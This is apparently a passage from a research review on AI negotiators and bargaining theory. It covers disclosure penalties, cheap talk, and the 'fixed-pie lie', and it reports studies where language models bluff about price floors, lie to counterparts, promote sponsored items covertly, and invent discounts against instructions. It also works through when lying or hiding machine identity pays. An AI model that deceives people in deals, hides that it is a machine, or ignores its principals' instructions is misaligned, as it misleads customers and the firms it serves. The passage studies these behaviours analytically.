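An agent that wins more cooperation does not necessarily earn more. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent that always cooperates earns 1.8 points a round if people cooperate 60% of the time. An agent that always defects earns the same if people cooperate only 20% of the time. The selfish agents could therefore have earned more than the fair ones in a series of single encounters, even though people cooperated with them less. This calculation does not cover whether they could keep earning more from people who remember them and can go elsewhere.

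### What the hidden version tested

The students in the other half of Wang's experiment weren't told whether their partners were people or machines, and the main results were the same. Fair agents again did about as well as people, and the cooperative and selfish ones did worse. The label therefore can't fully explain why those two types did badly. Unless the messages gave the machines away, students evidently also disliked something about how those agents behaved.

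This concealment was milder than the kind that helped S++. The experimenters told these students that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans", so even students playing each other had reason to wonder whether their partner was a machine. Ishowo-Oloko's participants were told that the bot was a human.

A fair agent that does as well as a person may still do worse than it would if people thought it was human. Students rated the fair agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, and reached agreements to cooperate with them more often. With those advantages, the agents might have outperformed humans, as S++ did, if students had believed they were human. Fair agents did not clearly outperform people in the undisclosed version either, which is some evidence against this, but no student was told that a machine was definitely human. For a firm deciding whether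 to disclose, comparing the same agent presented as a machine and as a human matters more than knowing whether the agent matches a person.

### Labels that changed little

In some experiments, telling people about the machine made no detectable difference. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) arranged players in a line of five. In each of ten rounds, every player received 30 units that were worthless to them but valuable to their neighbours, and decided how much to give each neighbour. A bot took one of the places. It either gave away everything, favouring whoever had given it the most, or gave nothing.

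The main experiment hid the bots, but another 128 people played in 32 groups where the screen labelled the bot as a bot. With the generous bot, people finished with an average of 247.7 units with the label and 227.9 without it. With the stingy bot, the averages were 209.2 and 204.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there were few groups. The results for the generous bot are compatible with the label changing people's average by anything from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 27%.

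Shirado and colleagues were also interested in people's welfare rather than the bot's income, so their result is a poor test of whether disclosure reduces a machine's earnings. The generous bot gave away its 30 units regardless, so human wealth would have risen if people had responded to the label by giving less to the bot and more to each other. The averages did rise slightly, but chance could easily account for that.

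*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, though one without bargaining. The 1,997 participants played 11 rounds of a minority game, in which the less popular of two options pays more. Everyone played against 20 bots, but only some knew it. The two groups had different beliefs about their opponents, but their choices differed by only about 1% on average.

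The bots followed a script and ignored what participants did, so participants could not influence them through reward, punishment or persuasion. The best choice depended only on how many opponents picked each option, whether they were bots or people, so even someone who despised machines had no reason to play differently against them. But in bargaining, a person decides how much to give a particular counterpart and how much to tolerate from it.

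### Why the results differ

Better technology alone doesn't seem to remove the penalty for disclosure. S++ was better than people at sustaining cooperation, and Luo's chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but both lost their advantage once people knew they were dealing with a machine. In Godazgar's experiment, the AI label alone lowered people's offers. If people are curt with a machine or stop listening to it, they have little chance to find out how good it is.

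Fair conduct is also not enough by itself. S++ rewarded cooperation and punished persistent defection, much as a fair-minded person would, but people still held it against S++ that it was a machine. Wang's fair agents could also explain themselves, propose that both sides cooperate, answer doubts and get an agreement before anyone chose, whereas S++ could communicate only through its moves.

Conversation without fair conduct didn't secure cooperation either. Wang's selfish and cooperative agents also talked fluently and reached agreements about as often as people did, but students then cooperated with them less. Perhaps a machine that is openly labelled as one needs both fair conduct and a way to explain it. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. One used North American online workers who kept the same partner for 50 rounds, and the other used Chinese students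 who met a new partner each round. An experimenter could test the guess by giving the same fair agent to four groups, varying whether it can send messages and whether it is labelled as a machine or a human.

The freedom to leave probably explains more of the gap between the laboratory and the sales call. Laboratory participants have agreed to play and lose money if they walk out, so even a distrusted machine gets several rounds to show how it behaves. A customer can hang up before the chatbot has said anything useful, which may also be why later disclosure did less damage. Luo and colleagues report that their results hold after accounting for hang-ups, so hang-ups can't be the whole explanation, but customers who stay on the line can just as easily stop paying attention.

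Higher stakes alone don't obviously make people more tolerant of machines, since the largest penalty for disclosure came from a sale involving real money. What a person stands to lose by refusing may matter more than the size of the deal. Walmart's suppliers want the contract and have few other ways to negotiate it, so a procurement agent that disclosed it was a machine would probably lose much less than 80% of its deals. A firm that cold-calls strangers has far more to gain from hiding its machine.

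People seem to expect a penalty for using machines. Dvorak and colleagues found that participants were more likely to let ChatGPT decide for them when the other side couldn't tell.

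## Does lying about prices and preferences pay?

An agent that openly says it is a machine can still lie about the lowest price it will take. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, a paper on business ethics, describes a common belief that negotiators do better if they are skilled at bluffing, exaggeration and outright misrepresentation. But a bluff earns money only if it changes what the other side does, and a buyer who expects every seller to bluff has little reason to respond.

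### "I cannot go below 80"

Suppose the lowest price a seller will accept for a desk is equally likely to be $60 or $80. A buyer who would pay up to $90 can make her one offer. Before he does, she tells him, "I cannot go below $80."

If the buyer believed a seller who said her floor was $80, and offered her that much, a seller with a floor of $60 would make $20 by saying the same thing. Every seller therefore says it, so the buyer learns nothing from it. Offering $80 earns him $10 for certain, while offering $60 earns him $30 half the time, or $15 on average, so he offers $60. A seller whose floor really is $80 can't convince him of that. She refuses his offer, and the two lose a deal worth $10.

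Economists call a bargainer's statement about prices or preferences cheap talk when making it costs nothing and doesn't directly change what anyone earns. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that it is always rational to ignore cheap talk if the speaker is only babbling, and to babble if nobody listens. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk can't improve on that outcome, according to *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. But bargainers both lose when a deal fails, and this shared interest leaves room for some honest talk.

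In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed that in such talk, when the two sides' interests partly agree, the informed side in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, who wants an employer to think she is somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she can't do.

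Suppose ability runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and Sally wants the employer to overestimate hers by 10 points. An exact claim is useless, because if the employer believed exact claims, Sally would add 10 to hers. But she can credibly say either "below 30" or "above 30", which the employer takes to mean about 15 or about 65. If her ability is 25, she wants the employer to think it is 35. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "below 30". If she wanted the employer to overestimate her by 25 points or more, the employer could learn nothing even from vague claims like these.

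Farrell and Gibbons (1989) argued in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* that a seller who sounds reluctant may get a better price but may also put the buyer off. If she badly needs the sale, she may do better by sounding keen.

Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of exchanges between buyers and sellers on eBay. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Buyers seem to take a round number as a sign that the seller will settle for less, and they are usually right, since those sellers were also more likely to accept a given discount.

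The two effects can keep the signal honest by giving sellers with low and high floors no reason to imitate each other. Suppose a round number cuts the price by 10% and raises the chance of a sale by 20%. A seller who would otherwise get $100 gains by using one if her floor is below $40, because the higher chance of a sale more than makes up for the lower profit. If her floor is $60, the lower price takes a quarter of her profit on each sale, and the higher chance of a sale doesn't make up for it.

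Ordinary messages also help people reach a deal. eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to offers in May 2016, which raised the chance of a deal by 7% for those who sent one (Backus and Tadelis, 2020, in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*). The effect built up over about four weeks, apparently because sellers were learning what to say. Experienced sellers were polite without gushing and pointed out fees that a buyer might not expect.

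eBay's data also suggest how a bargainer could gain from an extreme demand that nobody believes. People often propose the midpoint between the last two offers, and the other side accepts it more often than slightly more generous proposals. Backus and Tadelis note that someone who expects this would do well to start from an extreme position.

### Hiding a limit without saying anything

A seller can hide the lowest price she would accept by asking for more. In 1983 Chatterjee and Samuelson modelled this as a game in which the seller and the buyer each submit one sealed price. If the seller's price is lower than the buyer's, they trade halfway between the two, and otherwise they don't trade.

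Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give the standard example. The seller's floor *s* and the buyer's ceiling *b* can each be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each side knows only its own. In the most efficient equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, they write:

seller's offer = 2*s*/3 + 1/4

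buyer's offer = 2*b*/3 + 1/12

When prices can range from $0 to $100, a seller who would accept as little as $30 asks for $45. A buyer who would pay up to $60 offers $48.33, and they trade at the midpoint, $46.67. If the buyer would pay only up to $50, he would offer $41.67, and they would miss a trade worth a combined $20 to them.

Economists call this gap between someone's limit and their offer "shading." The table shows what the seller with a $30 floor would earn at three different asking prices if the buyer follows his formula.

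| Seller's ask | Chance of a deal | Average profit per deal | Average profit per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (her true floor) | 67.5% | $11.25 | $7.59 |
| $45 | 45% | $22.50 | $10.13 |
| $60 | 22.5% | $33.75 | $7.59 |

Some exaggeration pays for the seller, because doubling her profit on each deal more than makes up for losing a third of the deals. But if she exaggerates by twice as much, her total profit is the same as if she had asked an honest price.

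When both sides shade their offers, they trade only if the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. In 7 out of 32 meetings, the item is worth more to the buyer, but by less than $25, so they don't trade. They therefore miss 44% of the trades that would have helped. The missed trades are the least valuable, so the pair still get 84% of the possible surplus.

Averaged over every possible floor and ceiling, two honest traders would earn $8.33 each per meeting, while two traders who shade earn $7.03 each. But a seller who knew that the buyer was honest could raise her average to $11.11 by shading, and the buyer's would fall to $3.70. The same is true with the roles reversed.

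Nobody in this game has lied, because a seller who asks for $45 is not claiming that $45 is the lowest price they would accept. On Miceli-Barone and colleagues' scale, the ask would probably count as withholding information. A ban on false statements would therefore not recover the lost trades.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Also in 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no better set of rules could rescue every lost trade. Their theorem, as Ausubel and colleagues present it, needs these conditions:

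- Each side knows what the item is worth to it, but not what it is worth to the other, and the two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap in such a way that a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain and don't mind risk.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

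Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller trade every time the item is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. This includes haggling over many rounds, if both sides discount delay at the same rate.

A procedure can make honesty the best policy if it gives up some trades. Suppose a buyer and a seller each tell a mediator their limit in confidence. The mediator lets them trade only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, at the price their sealed offers would have produced. Neither can gain by misstating a limit, because the mediator already shades their offers for them. They lose the same trades as they would with sealed offers.

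A subsidy could save those trades. Whenever the buyer's stated ceiling is above the seller's stated floor, the buyer would pay the seller's floor and the seller would receive the buyer's ceiling. Each side's stated limit would then affect whether they trade but not the price that side pays or receives, so both could safely tell the truth. But if the seller's floor is $30 and the buyer's ceiling is $60, someone else has to provide the $30 difference. The theorem therefore rules out achieving both honesty and every worthwhile trade without outside money, but it doesn't show that honesty never benefits a bargainer.

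Its conditions also fail in many real markets. If everyone knows that a rice seller's floor is never above $1.20 and a buyer's ceiling is never below $1.70, they can always trade at $1.50 without revealing their limits. Competition also reduces misreporting. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result by Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams for markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. Each trader's misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traders, and the lost surplus shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square of that number. With ten times as many traders, misreporting falls to about a tenth and the loss to about a hundredth. A firm negotiating with the only maker of a part therefore has much more to gain from hiding its limit than one buying shopping carts from competing suppliers.

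People don't behave quite as the theorem assumes either. Farrell and Rabin mention an experiment by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman in which people who could talk while bargaining got more of the surplus than the theoretical maximum. Farrell and Rabin conclude that some people tell the truth even when they have a reason to lie, and add that people question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should. Both habits help people reach deals, but a program that lies can exploit them.

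### Giving up the oranges

In a 2016 conference paper, *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson designed a method of lying that exploits these habits. It lets the liar take most of the surplus while the other person thinks the deal is fair.

In one example, a man and a woman divide three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5. She values an apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, a fair deal gives her two apples and him one apple and all three oranges, so each gets a share they value at $20.

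Suppose she says instead that she likes all fruit equally. He now thinks that the whole basket is worth $30 to each of them and that a fair share is $15. She offers him all the oranges, which she never wanted, in return for all the apples. He gets fruit worth $15 to him and thinks she has done the same, but the apples are worth $30 to her.

Suppose a buyer and its supplier both prefer delivery in June. If the buyer finds this out first, it can insist on May, then "reluctantly" agree to June and ask for a discount in return. Gratch and colleagues trace this tactic to 1997 work by O'Connor and Carnevale. It succeeds partly because the lie confirms what people often already assume, that the other side's interests are completely opposed to their own. Psychologists call this assumption the fixed-pie bias.

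Gratch and colleagues turned the tactic into an optimisation problem. Each side ranks the issues by importance, and the ranking sets their points. With five issues, the most important is worth 5 points and the least important 1. The agent knows the other side's ranking and looks for the false ranking that earns it the most from a deal that still looks fair and efficient. If the issues are equal in size and can be divided freely, the best lie is to claim the same ranking as the other person, which Gratch and colleagues call the "fixed-pie lie".

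The lie helps the liar a lot when the two sides' true rankings are exact opposites. With five issues, two honest negotiators could get 10.5 points each. A liar would get 12.75 and leave the other side 7.5, so the other side loses more than the liar gains. Gratch and colleagues compared all 14,400 combinations of rankings for five issues and found that the lie never left the liar worse off. If the issues could be divided freely, it failed to help only when the two sides actually wanted the same things.

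Those results apply to an agent that already knows what the other side wants. An agent that doesn't know has to ask, and people expect it to share its own preferences in return. Gratch and colleagues therefore simulated an agent that asks which of two things the other side prefers and then claims the same preference. The simulated opponent always told the truth and accepted only offers that looked fair.

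Lying earned more than honesty when the agent had asked only a few questions, and again when it had asked enough to know the other side's full preference ranking. In between, honesty sometimes earned more. An agent that lies before it knows the other side's preferences may commit itself to a claim that later works against it. If it pretends to love apples and then finds that the other person hates them, it has to take the apples or admit the lie.

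To test whether this deception works on people, Gratch and colleagues asked 75 online participants to imagine dividing a basket of fruit with an opponent. Each participant read a conversation that ended in the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied.

| Opponent's statements | Participants who accepted | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie lie | 88% | 3.73 |
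| Honest | 58% | 2.81 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 |

Participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent. They were a little more satisfied with the liar's offer, though that difference could be due to chance.

The honest opponent in this study was greedy. It made the same lopsided offer as the liar but let people see how lopsided it was. Gratch and colleagues did not test an honest agent that made a fair offer. If the acceptance rates carried over to the apples and oranges, the liar would average $26.40, the honest but greedy opponent $17.40, and an honest agent with a fair offer at most $20. Lying would still earn more, but by much less than the comparison with a greedy opponent suggests.

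No money changed hands, and participants couldn't question the opponent or make a counter-offer. That matters because a simple counter-offer can defeat the lie. The man can propose that he take the apples and she take the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. Since she doesn't want oranges, she has to accept a worthless deal or take back what she said. Customers could also compare what they were told and discover that a firm had claimed different preferences to each of them. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, later found support for the model in a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people, so the tactic isn't just a product of the simplified task.

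### A liar that gives in

A lying agent looked less impressive in an experiment with real bargaining. In *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* (Stevens, Daamen and colleagues, 2018), 21 people, mostly students in Groningen, played a game in which two players divide nine points. Each player has a private minimum and profits only from points above it. Both announce a minimum before bargaining, and either can lie.

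Everyone played against two programs. The "fair" agent aimed for an even split of the profit and became less generous if the person's announced minimums were suspiciously high on average. The "unfair" agent routinely lied about its minimum and demanded a lot, no matter how honest the person was.

People averaged 12.2 points against the fair agent and 12.5 against the unfair one, which is not a significant difference. Stevens and colleagues were studying how people learn to negotiate and did not report what the agents earned, so these results don't show whether lying earned the agent anything.

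The other results allow a rough estimate of each agent's profit. The minimums in each set of 12 rounds left 42 points of profit to divide. People reached a deal in 60% of rounds with the fair agent and 75% with the unfair one. If the failed rounds were typical, people shared about 25 points with the fair agent and 31 with the unfair one, which would have left the agents about 13 and 19 points respectively. The unfair agent may therefore have done better, but deals were probably more common in rounds with more to share, and the difference in agreement rates wasn't statistically significant.

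Even if the unfair agent did earn more, the lie may not be the reason. The agent usually accepted what a person declared to be a final offer if it would gain at least one point. This probably explains why it closed so many deals despite lying and making high demands. To isolate the effect of the lie, an experimenter would have to compare two agents that make the same offers and concessions and differ only in the minimum they announce.

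The people lied too, overstating their minimums by a little over one point on average against either agent. The top scorers lied less to the fair agent, which punished exaggeration. When Stevens and colleagues ran simulated players against both agents, an honest, cooperative one did very well with the fair agent and badly with the unfair one.

Their next experiment shows that toughness can hurt the other side without helping the agent. In 11 pairs, a more sophisticated program secretly chose one player's moves, bargaining aggressively with people it classified as aggressive. It averaged 13.9 points, about what people earned against each other, but its partners averaged only 9.7. The program quit somewhat more often than people did, and its pairs closed fewer deals. Stevens and colleagues don't list announcing a minimum among the moves in this experiment, so it tests hard bargaining more than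 lying.

### When does the lie earn more than the truth?

Suppose the seller in the earlier example, who says she cannot go below $80, has a real floor of $60. She knows the buyer would pay up to $100, and they split the difference between his ceiling and the floor he believes she has. If she tells the truth, the price is $80 and she gains $20. If she lies and he believes her, the price is $90 and she gains $30. Lying therefore earns her more on average if more than two-thirds of the deals that honesty would have closed still close.

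Some buyers won't believe her, and they won't all react the same way. Suppose she meets ten buyers. Six believe her and pay $90, two ignore the claim and settle at $80, and two walk away. She makes $220, compared with $200 from telling all ten the truth. If one of the six had walked away instead, she would have made $190, which is less than she would have made by telling the truth.

If the seller claims a floor of $90 instead of $80, the price rises to $95 and her gain to $35, which is only $5 more. The bolder lie isn't worth telling if it drives away more than one in seven of the buyers who would have accepted the smaller one, because each extra dollar she claims brings her 50 cents, while each failed deal costs her the whole $35.

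In Rasmusen's (2020) general model of bargaining, both players choose how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium is an even split, unless one player is more averse to risk and so gets less. This could favour a large firm over its suppliers, because a firm with thousands of small contracts can absorb a few failed negotiations, while a supplier may depend on one of those contracts.

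A seller gains less from lying if the buyer can check her claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because the other side can verify what they say. A seller whose lowest acceptable price really is $80 could then show an invoice to prove it, and the buyer would grow suspicious of anyone who didn't. It is much easier to check what a competitor charges than how much a firm cares about delivery dates, which favours lies about preferences over invented rival bids.

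Participants in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues found AI less trustworthy than people, so a claim may convince fewer buyers once they know it comes from a machine. That would give an agent that plans to lie another reason to hide that it is a machine. Buyers who catch the agent lying may also punish it in later deals, a loss that none of these sums include.

Even within a single deal, the agent has to know how far it can push. The seller in the example knew that the buyer would pay $100. If his ceiling had really been $78, her claim would have ended the talks, while telling the truth would have led to a deal at $69. An agent that misjudges people therefore loses deals by lying, just as it does by making offers that are too low. The programs in these experiments followed rules for lying that researchers had written, whereas a language model has to judge for itself what to claim and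 how far to push it.

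## Do language models lie when they bargain, and does it earn them anything?

Language models bluff even when nobody tells them to. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery haggling experiment, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 would have taken $1.32 for a loaf of bread, but it told the buyer "I can't go below $2.30" and sold the loaf for that price. A seller run by GPT-5.2 volunteered that its minimum for two pounds of bananas was $1.20 and still got $1.55. The bread seller kept 74% of the surplus and the banana seller 44%, but these two trials were chosen from 1,600 as illustrations, and the average gain from lying was much smaller.

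### Five models and ten groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested two Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5) and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent a message and a price. They traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-price game. The highest price the buyer could accept was always above the lowest the seller could accept, so a deal could always benefit both.

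The experiment had four information conditions: both agents were given both reservation prices, only the seller was, only the buyer was, or each was given only its own. An agent that wasn't given the other's reservation price was given the range it came from. Each model played 80 trials in each condition. GPT-5.2 then scored honesty on the researchers' scale from 0 to 4, using the messages, the offers and the true reservation prices.

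Agents that knew both sides' limits when the other side didn't scored between 1.01 and 1.26 on average. A score of 2 means keeping quiet without misleading anyone, and 1 means making claims that are misleading but technically true. Outright lies were rarer. When each agent knew only its own limit, sellers scored lower than buyers in all five models.

Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus. The opposite happened with every model.

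| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents conceded towards extreme opening offers from the uninformed ones. Their rice sellers had floors between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyers had ceilings between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose, for example, that a seller with a floor of $1.65 knows the buyer's ceiling is $2.55. The seller has no reason to ask for more than $2.55, but the buyer, who doesn't know the floor, can open at $1.20. If they meet halfway, the price is about $1.88 and the seller gets only a quarter of the surplus. If neither knew the other's limit, they might open at $1.20 and $3.00, meet at $2.10 and split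 the surplus evenly.

An informed seller could avoid this by insisting on $2.50, but these agents hardly ever held out, and they closed at least 97.5% of their deals in every condition. In one trial over bottled water, a buyer that knew the seller's floor was $3.03 opened at $3.50. It also claimed that most stores sold the same water for well under $4, although its own alternative was to pay $4.88. It paid $4.10 and kept 42% of the surplus, so the false claim did not make up for its soft bargaining.

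### A model can't beat itself

This design can't show whether lying earned the models anything, because each model bargained with a copy of itself. Suppose a model lies so well as a seller that it takes 80% of the surplus. Its copy, playing the buyer, gets the other 20%, so the model averages 50% over the two roles. An honest model that always splits the surplus evenly also averages 50%. Only failed deals can change this average, which is always half the share of negotiations that end in a deal.

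Miceli-Barone and colleagues plot each model's honesty against its average earnings. The honesty scores range from 1.11 for Opus 4.7 to about 1.36 for the two GPT models and Qwen, while the earnings are all within one percentage point of each other. The earnings had to be this close because the deal rates were so high. Testing whether honesty lowers earnings would require the models to bargain with a common opponent.

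The uninformed side's larger share doesn't show whether lying helped the informed side either. An informed Sonnet seller scored 1.09 for honesty and kept 29% of the surplus, but the experiment had no honest Sonnet seller with the same information, and such a seller might have kept even less.

### Training for profit

Reinforcement learning gives a better comparison, because the trained agent bargains with an untrained one. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm raises the probability of the choices that earned the most reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with nothing added for lying.

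They used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how tightly they restrict each update to the model. The table shows what changed when, as in training, the trained agent knew both price limits and its opponent did not. Price is on a scale from 0 at the seller's floor to 1 at the buyer's ceiling, so with a floor of $1 and a ceiling of $2, a change of 0.45 is 45 cents.

| Trained agent | Price | Agent's own earnings | Honesty score |
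|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

Agents trained for profit earned more, and the judge found them less honest. But the CISPO seller, whose honesty fell furthest, gained the least. It charged so much that its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller. The average price in the deals it closed was slightly above the buyer's ceiling, so the buyer would have done better to walk away.

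The sellers' honesty fell even further when neither side knew the other's limit, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. They also earned less in that setting than before training, by a reported 0.10 and 0.28. They had learned to bargain knowing the buyer's ceiling, so they presumably kept asking high prices without knowing which buyers could pay. The sizes of these earnings changes are uncertain because the changes for buyer and seller should add up to the change in the deal rate, but for the CISPO seller in the table they come to −0.48 instead of −0.28.

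Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself, but it did not learn to cooperate. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and total welfare fell by up to 0.14, meaning that up to 14 more negotiations in every hundred ended with nothing for either side. In the main text, they attribute this loss to two trained agents facing each other, but in the appendix they report 0.14 for a trained seller facing an untrained buyer and 0.08 for two trained agents.

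### Did the lies earn the money?

Training raised profits and lowered honesty scores, but the lies may not have produced the profits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the language stayed bland while the offers became more aggressive. In their example, a salt seller can accept no less than $4.52 and the buyer should pay no more than $6.17. Before training, the seller says it is happy to offer a fair price and asks for $5.50, and the judge gives it a 2 for honesty. After joint training, it suggests discussing "a mutually agreeable deal" and asks for $7.00, and the judge gives it a 0. They settle in the next round at $6.50, which is 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

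Neither opening message contains a false statement. The seller may have lied in the second round, which the example leaves out. But the judge could also see the offers and the true prices, so it may have marked the seller down for greed. If it did that often, the honesty score would fall whenever an agent bargained harder, even if everything the agent said was true.

Changing the reward used in training also affected honesty and profit differently. The reward normally depended on how an attempt ranked among 16 attempts at the same negotiation. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used actual earnings instead, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, but its price gain shrank only from 0.46 to 0.40. With GRPO, honesty fell almost as much as it had under the ranking reward, while the price gain shrank by a fifth. If lies were producing most of the gain, the loss of honesty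 and the price gain should have changed by more similar proportions.

When neither side knew the other's limit, the jointly trained GRPO buyer lowered the price slightly, by 0.045, against an untrained seller, and its honesty score did not change significantly.

The judge's scores for the untrained opponents are also suspicious. When an untrained buyer faced the GRPO seller, its credulity score rose by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. The seller's new messages may have made the buyer more credulous, or the judge may have inferred credulity from the bad prices the buyer accepted.

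The results are consistent with an agent that learned mainly to demand more and picked up some misleading talk as a side effect. If so, an honest agent could have earned much of the same profit by making the same offers.

### Selling to people

Machines can bargain well with people, but it is much less clear that they need to lie to do it. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The students knew their partner was an AI. In 68 negotiations over the price of a small property, GPT-5, as the buyer, took 60.3% of the surplus. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, it took 46.2%, which was not significantly different from half. Zhu and colleagues measured lying only in negotiations between machines, so these results don't show whether GPT-5 lied to the students or whether lying helped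 it.

The best evidence on misleading people comes from selling, where the price is fixed and the machine is used to influence what the customer picks. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans chose an e-book from a selection in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five recent models.

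| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score that counts people who noticed no promotion as zero. Disclosing the sponsorship hurt the seller little, if at all. The labelled and unlabelled versions differed by 5.7 points, which was not significant, although the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the two versions about three weeks apart, rather than randomly assigning people between them at the same time.

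Instructing the chatbot to hide its aim reduced its success at selling sponsored books far more than labeling them did. The chatbot had to give up some of the tactics that worked, such as tailoring its pitch to the customer and describing rival books briefly and blandly. A seller of sponsored books would therefore have done better to promote them openly, with labels, than covertly.

Lying played little part. Outright fabrications were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The chatbot mostly praised the sponsored books and attached caveats to the rest. Those caveats were the tactic most strongly linked to success. This resembles the grocery agents, which misled more often than they lied. However, the participants were choosing a free book worth about $7, so they had little reason to question a recommendation. After they learned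 about the promotion, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about five points in all three versions with a persuasive chatbot, including the labelled one.

A selling agent can also make false statements that hurt the firm it sells for. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), which tests language models as salespeople with simulated customers, reports that the models sometimes invented discounts to close a sale, despite instructions to stick to the script. The firm then has to honour the discount or break the agent's promise.

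### How much do liars win from other machines?

Zhu and colleagues ran a tournament in which 13 models negotiated with one another. A model could therefore gain at another model's expense, whereas in self-play its gain is also its own loss. A language-model judge counted the lies. For every hundred messages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies, GPT-5.2 about 34 and xAI's Grok 4 about 11.

In 3,270 deals with several terms, the side that lied more tended to get more. A typical difference in lying between the two sides (one standard deviation) went with an extra 1.9 percentage points of the surplus for the side that lied more. This correlation doesn't show that lying caused the gain, because models that bargain harder may also lie more. The analysis also leaves out failed negotiations, so it misses any deals lost because of lying. If a liar keeps 51.9% of each deal instead of 50%, losing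 one in 27 of the deals it would otherwise have closed cancels the gain.

Most models lied more when price was the only issue, probably because claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 23 lies per hundred messages to 50, yet it finished twelfth out of 13 in the price negotiations. Frequent lying evidently doesn't make up for weak bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternative offers, and that the models it tested lacked the range of strategies people use.

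A lie can influence a model that is told it. In a transcript in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 makes a false claim about its costs, and the GPT-5.1 buyer later uses that claim to explain its decision. This shows that the lie entered the buyer's reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the lie changed the price.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents compete for business by bidding, with instructions that either allowed deception or didn't mention it. The agents deceived in most bids either way. When the instructions allowed deception, GPT-5 used more of it in its bids but didn't win more often. In bidding over several turns, some of the stronger models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. The paper suggests that the agents confused telling more lies with being more persuasive.

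In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) made a language model more or less honest by adjusting its internal activity. They compared that activity on 200 pairs of prompts, one requesting a lie and the other the truth, and worked out the direction in which it differed. Pushing the activity along that direction while the model writes makes lies more likely, and pushing it the other way makes them less likely. In simulated sales conversations, dishonesty could help the model reach its sales goal, but adjusting the activity this way let it sell more at a given level of honesty. They worked mainly with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a simulated customer.

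These findings are compatible, because a model that is allowed to lie may do it badly. A salesperson can therefore lose some sales by being honest even if a bidder gains nothing from being allowed to lie.

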